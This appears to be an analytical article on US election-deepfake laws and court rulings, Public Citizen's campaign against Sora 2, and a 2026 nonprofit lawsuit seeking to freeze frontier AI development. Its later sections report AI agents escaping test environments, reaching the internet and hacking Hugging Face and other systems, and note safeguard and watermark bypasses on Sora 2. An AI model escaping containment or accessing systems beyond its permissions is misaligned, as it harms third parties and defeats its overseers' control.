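Most of the state laws require disclosure, so a campaign may run a fake if a label identifies it as one. Most of these disclosure laws apply only in the last 90 days before an election. Colorado also requires the file's metadata to name the tool that made the deepfake and the date and time it was made. A few states ban deceptive fakes even with a label. Texas does so for 30 days before an election, Minnesota mainly for 90 days, and Maryland year-round. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* also lists Oregon as a state with a ban, but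 Axios counts it as a disclosure state.

State laws can cover people whom the federal statute does not. Minnesota's law covers any "person" who knowingly spreads a deepfake to hurt a candidate or influence an election, so it would apply to an outside group that ran Adams's ad. In most states the candidate in the fake can sue, but in Maryland only the state can act, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein.

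Bans and disclosure laws can overlap, because a label can sometimes keep a video legal even in a state with a ban. Minnesota's ban covers only fakes realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe, and federal judges have held that videos labelled as parody fall outside it.

### The free speech cases

Much of the litigation involves one video. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts as "Mr Reagan", published a mock campaign ad in which an AI voice imitated Kamala Harris. Kohls labelled it parody, but Elon Musk shared it on X without saying it was parody. California Governor Gavin Newsom called Musk's post misleading and signed a bill to outlaw such videos, according to *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), a case page from Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. Kohls sued California and Minnesota.

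The California law, AB 2839, prohibited realistic fakes that were likely to harm a candidate or undermine confidence in an election. It allowed parody only with a label, and it let anyone who received a fake sue. Judge John Mendez struck it down in August 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025) sets out the reasoning:

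1. The law regulates speech because of its content. It also takes sides, since it punishes fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that flatter one.
2. California must therefore show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means.
3. Protecting elections is a compelling interest, and deepfakes do threaten it. Before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, for example, voters got robocalls in which a fake Joe Biden told them not to vote.
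4. But California had not shown that milder measures would fail. It could rely on fact-checking, public education and existing defamation law.

Mendez also suggested that California could write a narrower law that prohibited false statements about when and where to vote, or that allowed only candidates who had suffered actual harm to sue.

A second California law, AB 2655, would have required social media platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). Mendez struck it down for a different reason, finding in the *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. California enacted another deepfake bill, AB 502,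 in September 2026.

Hawaii's case is more worrying for Public Citizen, because Hawaii allowed fakes that carried a label. But its label rules were strict. The text had to be at least as large as any other text in the video and stay on screen throughout, and anyone who altered existing footage had to cite the original. Judge Shanlyn Park struck the law down in January 2026, after the satirical website the Babylon Bee sued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) quotes Park's opinion at length. Park found that the state had not ruled out milder measures, and that a ban on "reckless disregard of the risk" of harming a candidate was too vague for speakers to follow. A law with a simple label and a clearer standard might fare better in court.

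In February 2026 a federal appeals court refused to block Minnesota's ban while Kohls's suit continues, but it did not decide whether the ban is constitutional. Mary Franson, a state legislator who had reposted Musk's unlabelled copy of the video, had joined the suit. Colloton (2026), in *Kohls v. Ellison*, explained that Kohls could not sue because labelled parodies are not deepfakes under the law. Franson could sue, but she had waited more than sixteen months to ask for an order blocking the law, which she had voted for.

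A misinformation expert hired by Minnesota for its defence used ChatGPT to help draft a declaration about deepfakes, which cited an article that did not exist. The trial judge threw the declaration out.

X Corp., Musk's company, is also challenging the Minnesota law. In December 2025 the same judge dismissed its Section 230 claim because X had not shown that it was likely to break the law, but put off ruling on its free speech claim, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. X has since filed an amended complaint, which the state has also asked the judge to dismiss, as Law360 reported in *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*.

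In September 2026, U.S. District Judge Susan Watters found that Montana's law, which had brought Public Citizen's count to 25, violated the First Amendment. She ruled for a political action committee accused of breaking the law, as Hansen reported in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*. The judges who reached the free speech question in California, Hawaii and Montana all ruled against the state. These rulings do not bind courts elsewhere, but they give opponents of the other laws arguments they can reuse.

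### The fight over preemption

Congress could void the state laws much faster than the courts could. In May 2025, the same week Public Citizen announced that a 25th state had passed one, a House committee took up a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI rules for ten years. Public Citizen used its announcement to attack the moratorium, pointing out that Congress had passed no protections against election deepfakes.

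After that moratorium and a second attempt failed in Congress, President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. An order cannot override state laws by itself, so it also asked officials to draft a bill for Congress that would. The order listed some kinds of state law that the bill should spare, including child safety rules, but did not list laws on election deepfakes.

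In May 2026 Public Citizen was still accusing the administration and some Republicans in Congress of trying to force preemption through, and Beller urged Congress to leave the states' authority intact. By early December Congress had passed neither a general preemption law nor a national standard for election deepfakes. Axios reported that House Democrats had planned to push a deepfake bill in 2027 if they won the chamber.

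### The 2026 midterms

The November 2026 midterms were the first national elections in which most states had deepfake laws. Political AI video was far more common by then, and Public Citizen had named OpenAI's Sora 2 as one source of it. Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026), citing the journalism institute Poynter, put this spending at more than 3,000 times the 2024 level. That implies a 2024 total of at most about $62,000, so the multiple mostly reflects how little spending was counted in 2024.

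The laws had not made disclosure normal across the country. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the Wesleyan Media Project, which studies political advertising, had found 220 political videos made at least partly with AI, and that more than 70 percent of them did not disclose it.

But the figures cannot show how many of those videos broke a law, because most of the state laws cover realistic fakes of real people, while many of the ads used AI only in place of stock footage. The Wesleyan count also ran to 11 October, and a 90-day rule for the November election took effect only on 5 August, so an unlabelled ad from the spring could have been legal even in a state with a disclosure law. One of the deepfakes showed a Senate candidate in Texas delivering a fabricated monologue, and the Texas ban covers only the last 30 days before an election.

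The national totals also don't separate states with laws from states without them. To find out whether the laws work, researchers would need to compare how often campaigns label realistic fakes of candidates in the two groups of states, counting only ads that ran while the rules applied.

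## From withdrawing Sora 2 to suing to stop new models

In autumn 2025 OpenAI released Sora 2, which turns a written description into realistic video, and an app for sharing the results in an endless feed like TikTok's. On 11 November Branch wrote to Altman and sent copies to House and Senate oversight committees and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law.

In Public Citizen's *Urgent Demand to Remove the Sora 2 AI Video Tool*, Branch told OpenAI to take the model off every public platform: the iPhone and Android apps, the website, and the Microsoft service through which other businesses could build on it. Before any new release, he wanted OpenAI to work with legal experts, civil rights organisations and democracy advocates, and to offer "guarantees against the profound social risks", a standard few products could meet. The letter also gave OpenAI little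 reason to comply, because it cited no statute that OpenAI had broken. Weissman's letters on the restructuring had asked officials to enforce charity law.

### The evidence against Sora 2

On political disinformation, Branch relied on a test by NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news. NewsGuard asked Sora 2 for videos of 20 false claims and got convincing, news-style footage for 16 of them. The videos included Russian disinformation and invented reports of police and political actions.

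This shows that the filters would often fail to stop someone trying to make a fake, but not how many users tried or how many viewers believed the results. Branch warned that Sora 2 would further erode trust in video before the 2026 midterms. The national totals for AI ads in those elections do not show which tools the campaigns used.

His evidence on people's likenesses is more direct because it concerns videos users had already made. Living people were supposed to appear only if they had opted in, yet users made videos of the actor Bryan Cranston without his consent. Researchers got past the safeguards against impersonation within 24 hours of the launch. Users also made videos of dead celebrities, including Robin Williams and Martin Luther King Jr., until complaints from their estates led OpenAI to pause such videos.

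The opt-in system made one kind of harassment easier. Users made fetish videos of some women who had agreed to let others use their likeness through a feature called "cameo". The videos contained no nudity, so rules against fake nudes would not cover them. Branch also reported age-inappropriate videos involving people who appeared to be minors. He gave no figures, so it is hard to tell how widespread either problem was.

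Copyright differs from Branch's other grounds because film studios can afford to sue for themselves. OpenAI at first let users generate copyrighted characters unless the owner opted out, which led to clips of SpongeBob SquarePants cooking meth. It had begun to change that policy by the time Branch wrote.

OpenAI could fairly say that it had built in protections, including watermarks, and fixed problems as they came up. Branch answered that free online tools could remove the watermark in under four minutes. He also thought the real fault was the habit of fixing things afterwards, a policy of "ask forgiveness, not permission". That is a good argument for testing products before release, particularly where a victim cannot undo the harm. It is a weaker argument for an indefinite ban, because OpenAI could repair some of the faults he listed.

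In March 2026, four months after the letter, OpenAI announced that it would shut down the Sora app. The timing alone does not show that Public Citizen influenced the decision.

### From one product to the whole industry

The Sora letter was about what people might do with an AI system, but by the summer of 2026 Public Citizen was also worried about what AI systems were doing without anyone's instructions. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from their test environments, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI did not discover this until days later, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, which Public Citizen and three other nonprofits filed that November. The basic facts are not in dispute. The blogger Hetzscholdt (2026) points out in *Four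 nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* that OpenAI acknowledged the incident and Hugging Face published its own findings.

In August Public Citizen dismissed the AI companies' joint warning letter as hypocritical. In September, after OpenAI disclosed further incidents, the group called for civil and criminal investigations, and on 12 November it filed a lawsuit.

Public Citizen's co-plaintiffs in San Francisco Superior Court are Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, which all campaign to hold technology companies to account. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, leads their legal team. The plaintiffs are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies that develop AI. They are also suing the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that Public Citizen had asked California to dissolve.

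EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs want two court orders. One would bar each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best it had on the day the plaintiffs sued. The other would bar the companies from letting AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable AI. ChatGPT and Claude could stay on the market, but their makers could not train more capable successors, even for internal use. These orders would stop work at a much earlier stage than the Sora letter, which had asked for safeguards before release.

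### The legal theory

The plaintiffs are using California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which lets courts stop "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. Their case runs roughly as follows:

1. A practice is unlawful under the UCL if it breaks some other law.
2. California law forbids public nuisances, which are activities that endanger health or obstruct the use of property for a considerable number of people. A factory that poisons a town's air is a classic example.
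3. The companies' AI work is a public nuisance because it endangers public health and interferes with property such as other people's computers.
4. The companies know of the danger, since their own leaders have described it, and they have no reliable way to control their systems.
5. The plaintiffs have had to spend resources on the problem, which gives them the right to sue.
6. The court should therefore order the companies to stop.

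Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), a blog post on the filing, lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves, generation after generation;
- developing AGI or superintelligence;
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
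- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

A court could call some of these practices unlawful much more easily than others. Hacking is already a crime when a person does it, so the dispute would be about whether a company is liable for hacking that its agent did unprompted. No statute forbids developing AGI, so the plaintiffs need the judge to accept that the research itself is a nuisance or "unfair".

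### The executives' warnings

Much of the complaint's opening consists of the defendants' own words. In 2015 Altman said that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. Two days before the suit, Anthropic told prospective investors that the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The plaintiffs also cite a Google DeepMind paper that describes AGI as plausible by 2030 and warns of harms that could "permanently destroy humanity".

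Such statements help show that the companies knew of the danger and make it awkward for defence lawyers to dismiss it as science fiction. But some are much better evidence than others. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, compared AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014, and Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity in February 2015, months before OpenAI existed. Neither was describing a defendant's product. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta only listed concerns about misuse and control. Anthropic's filing is more useful to the plaintiffs because it is recent and concerns the company's own business. But companies routinely list remote risks in such filings, partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits.

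None of these people conceded that their companies cannot control their current systems. The plaintiffs infer a lack of control from the fact that developers do not fully understand how their models work. Hetzscholdt objects that nobody can predict with complete certainty how aircraft or medicines will behave either, and that society permits them because people can assess and manage the risks. He is right that incomplete understanding is not the same as a lack of control. However, his examples also support Public Citizen's position that AI developers should have to prove safety before release, as drug companies must.

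### Can the plaintiffs sue?

Since 2004, private plaintiffs have been able to sue under the UCL only if they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. The four groups say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threat from AI (ABC News, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026).

California precedent supports them. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), a doctors' association had spent some 200 hours of staff time responding to an insurer's policy on referrals. The California Supreme Court held that this could count as a loss, provided the spending served a mission the group already had and was separate from the cost of the lawsuit or of preparing it. Irreplaceable, whose diverted work EconoTimes specifically mentions, will have to show what it gave up and when.

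It will also have to show that the defendants caused the expense, which may be harder for Google, Meta and SpaceX than for OpenAI and Anthropic. The complaint opens with five incidents, all involving systems from OpenAI or Anthropic: the Hugging Face attack, an attempt to hack a university's digital library in New Mexico, unauthorised access to an Australian government health database, a false report to Philadelphia police, and the bypassing of a paywall around Georgia's vote counts. The claims in the opening pages against the other three companies are mainly warnings about the future.

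Federal courts are stricter about standing. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that an advocacy group cannot "spend its way into standing" by campaigning against something it opposes, so the plaintiffs have good reason to want the case kept in state court. In September 2026, a federal judge sent Florida's consumer protection suit against OpenAI back to state court, according to Chris Dickerson's *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (2026). That ruling does not bind a judge in California, but it suggests moving such a case to federal court may not be easy.

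### Stopping a disaster before it happens

The UCL allows an order against a company that "proposes to engage" in an unlawful practice, so the plaintiffs need not wait for a catastrophe, but they do need to persuade a judge that serious harm is likely. Courts are generally reluctant to stop a nuisance in advance when the harm is only possible. Even Amodei's 25 percent, an appalling risk, means he thinks things will probably go well. Before the suit, lawyers had voiced scepticism in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* about suing to prevent an AI catastrophe.

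The plaintiffs' best reply is that the harm has begun. The hacking incidents are real, and a judge could treat them as a nuisance without accepting any claim about human extinction. But the systems behind those incidents already existed on 12 November, so the freeze the plaintiffs seek on more capable systems would leave the existing ones running. The incidents would better support an order to contain AI agents properly, test them offline and report escapes at once.

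There is even less evidence on biological weapons, which none of the five incidents involved. Public Citizen claimed in the heading of its press release that the companies' systems "proliferate bioweapons", but the complaint opens more cautiously, with the companies' own statements that AI could enable such weapons.

To justify the full freeze, the plaintiffs have to rely on the severity of the possible harm. If a disaster would kill everyone, no court could compensate for it later, and a modest probability might be reason enough to act. This reasoning is sensible for policy, but accepting it would be a large step for a trial judge applying a state business statute. Hetzscholdt, who finds much of the safety evidence persuasive, calls the case for this injunction "considerably more difficult".

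### Measuring "more capable"

A court order has to specify what a company may not do, and "more capable" is hard to define. If Google trained a model that was better at mathematics than its best model of 12 November but worse at writing, a judge would have to decide whether that broke the order. The company could also make an old model more capable without any training, by giving it better tools or more computing time. Some improvements, such as better resistance to manipulation, would make a system both safer and more useful.

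The ban on autonomous AI research raises a similar problem. An engineer might spend only a few seconds approving each experiment an AI system proposes. Someone would have to decide whether the engineer or the AI system was directing that work.

A judge could address these problems by choosing a set of tests, using each company's scores on the filing date as a baseline and appointing experts to inspect new models. There is some precedent for technical oversight. After the US government's antitrust case against Microsoft, a committee of software experts monitored the company's compliance for years. However, the committee did not have to rank every new product by general intelligence, and Microsoft had agreed to the arrangement.

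The baseline would also treat the companies unequally. Each could keep matching its own best system, so the leading company would keep its lead while the order lasted. Developers outside the case, including those in China, could continue their work and overtake all five. The Trump administration has cited competition with China as its main reason for avoiding large-scale regulation, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

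On the other hand, an order against all five companies might make them stop together, which they could not safely agree to do themselves. The plaintiffs argue that competition pushes each firm towards more capable AI. Some chief executives have supported a slowdown, but rivals who agree to hold back may break competition law. Bot Mutiny notes that a separate lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. Companies that stopped under a court order would have a much better defence against such a claim.

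### Federal law, free speech and the role of courts

Federal law does not clearly bar the suit, because Congress has passed no general preemption law on AI. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September, which asks companies to commission outside safety checks. The accord sets no mandatory timeline and no penalties, so it would be a weak basis for claiming that federal rules leave no room for state law. The defendants could still argue that one county's court should not decide how fast a national industry develops.

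A free speech defence would start from the idea that software and the text it produces are forms of expression. This defence has worked against state deepfake laws, but those laws singled out speech by its content. The orders sought here would depend on a model's abilities, regardless of what it wrote. That makes the defence weaker, though judges have not settled how far the First Amendment protects building AI models.

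The more serious obstacle may be a California judicial doctrine that lets judges refuse relief under the UCL when a case would draw them into complex economic policy better left to legislators or regulators. An appeals court did so in *Desert Healthcare District v. PacifiCare* (2001), a dispute over how insurers pay for health care, and a freeze on frontier AI is a much bigger policy question. Public Citizen would reply that Congress has had years to act and has not, which explains why the group sued, but a judge may still decide to leave the matter to Congress.

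### Similar suits and the state of the case

State governments have asked for narrower limits, and only from OpenAI, as Claims Journal reports:

| Plaintiff | Defendant | Limit sought on new models |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | OpenAI | No new models without outside oversight |
| Eight other states | OpenAI | No self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values |
| Public Citizen and three other nonprofits | Five developers | No models more capable than each developer's best on 12 November 2026 |

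Florida made its request in September, in a suit it had filed in June over ChatGPT's effects on children and other users. The request was still pending in mid-November. Florida also wants the court to declare a public nuisance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*, so its case may offer an early test of the nonprofits' theory. The eight states sued in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others.

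The states have two advantages over Public Citizen. State officials can usually enforce consumer protection law without showing that they lost money. They are also asking for conditions that a company could in principle meet, which a judge worried about AI but wary of halting it would probably be more willing to impose.

OpenAI may defend itself against the nonprofits much as it responded to Florida. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, and that policy should cover the whole industry, "not just one company". The pause ended on 1 October. The nonprofits' suit names five companies, which largely answers the objection about singling one out, but OpenAI can still argue that its new safeguards make a court order unnecessary.

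Meta declined to comment on the nonprofits' suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond to reporters. No defendant had filed an answer by 13 November, the day after the suit. California gives defendants 30 days to respond after they receive a complaint, so none had to answer before mid-December.
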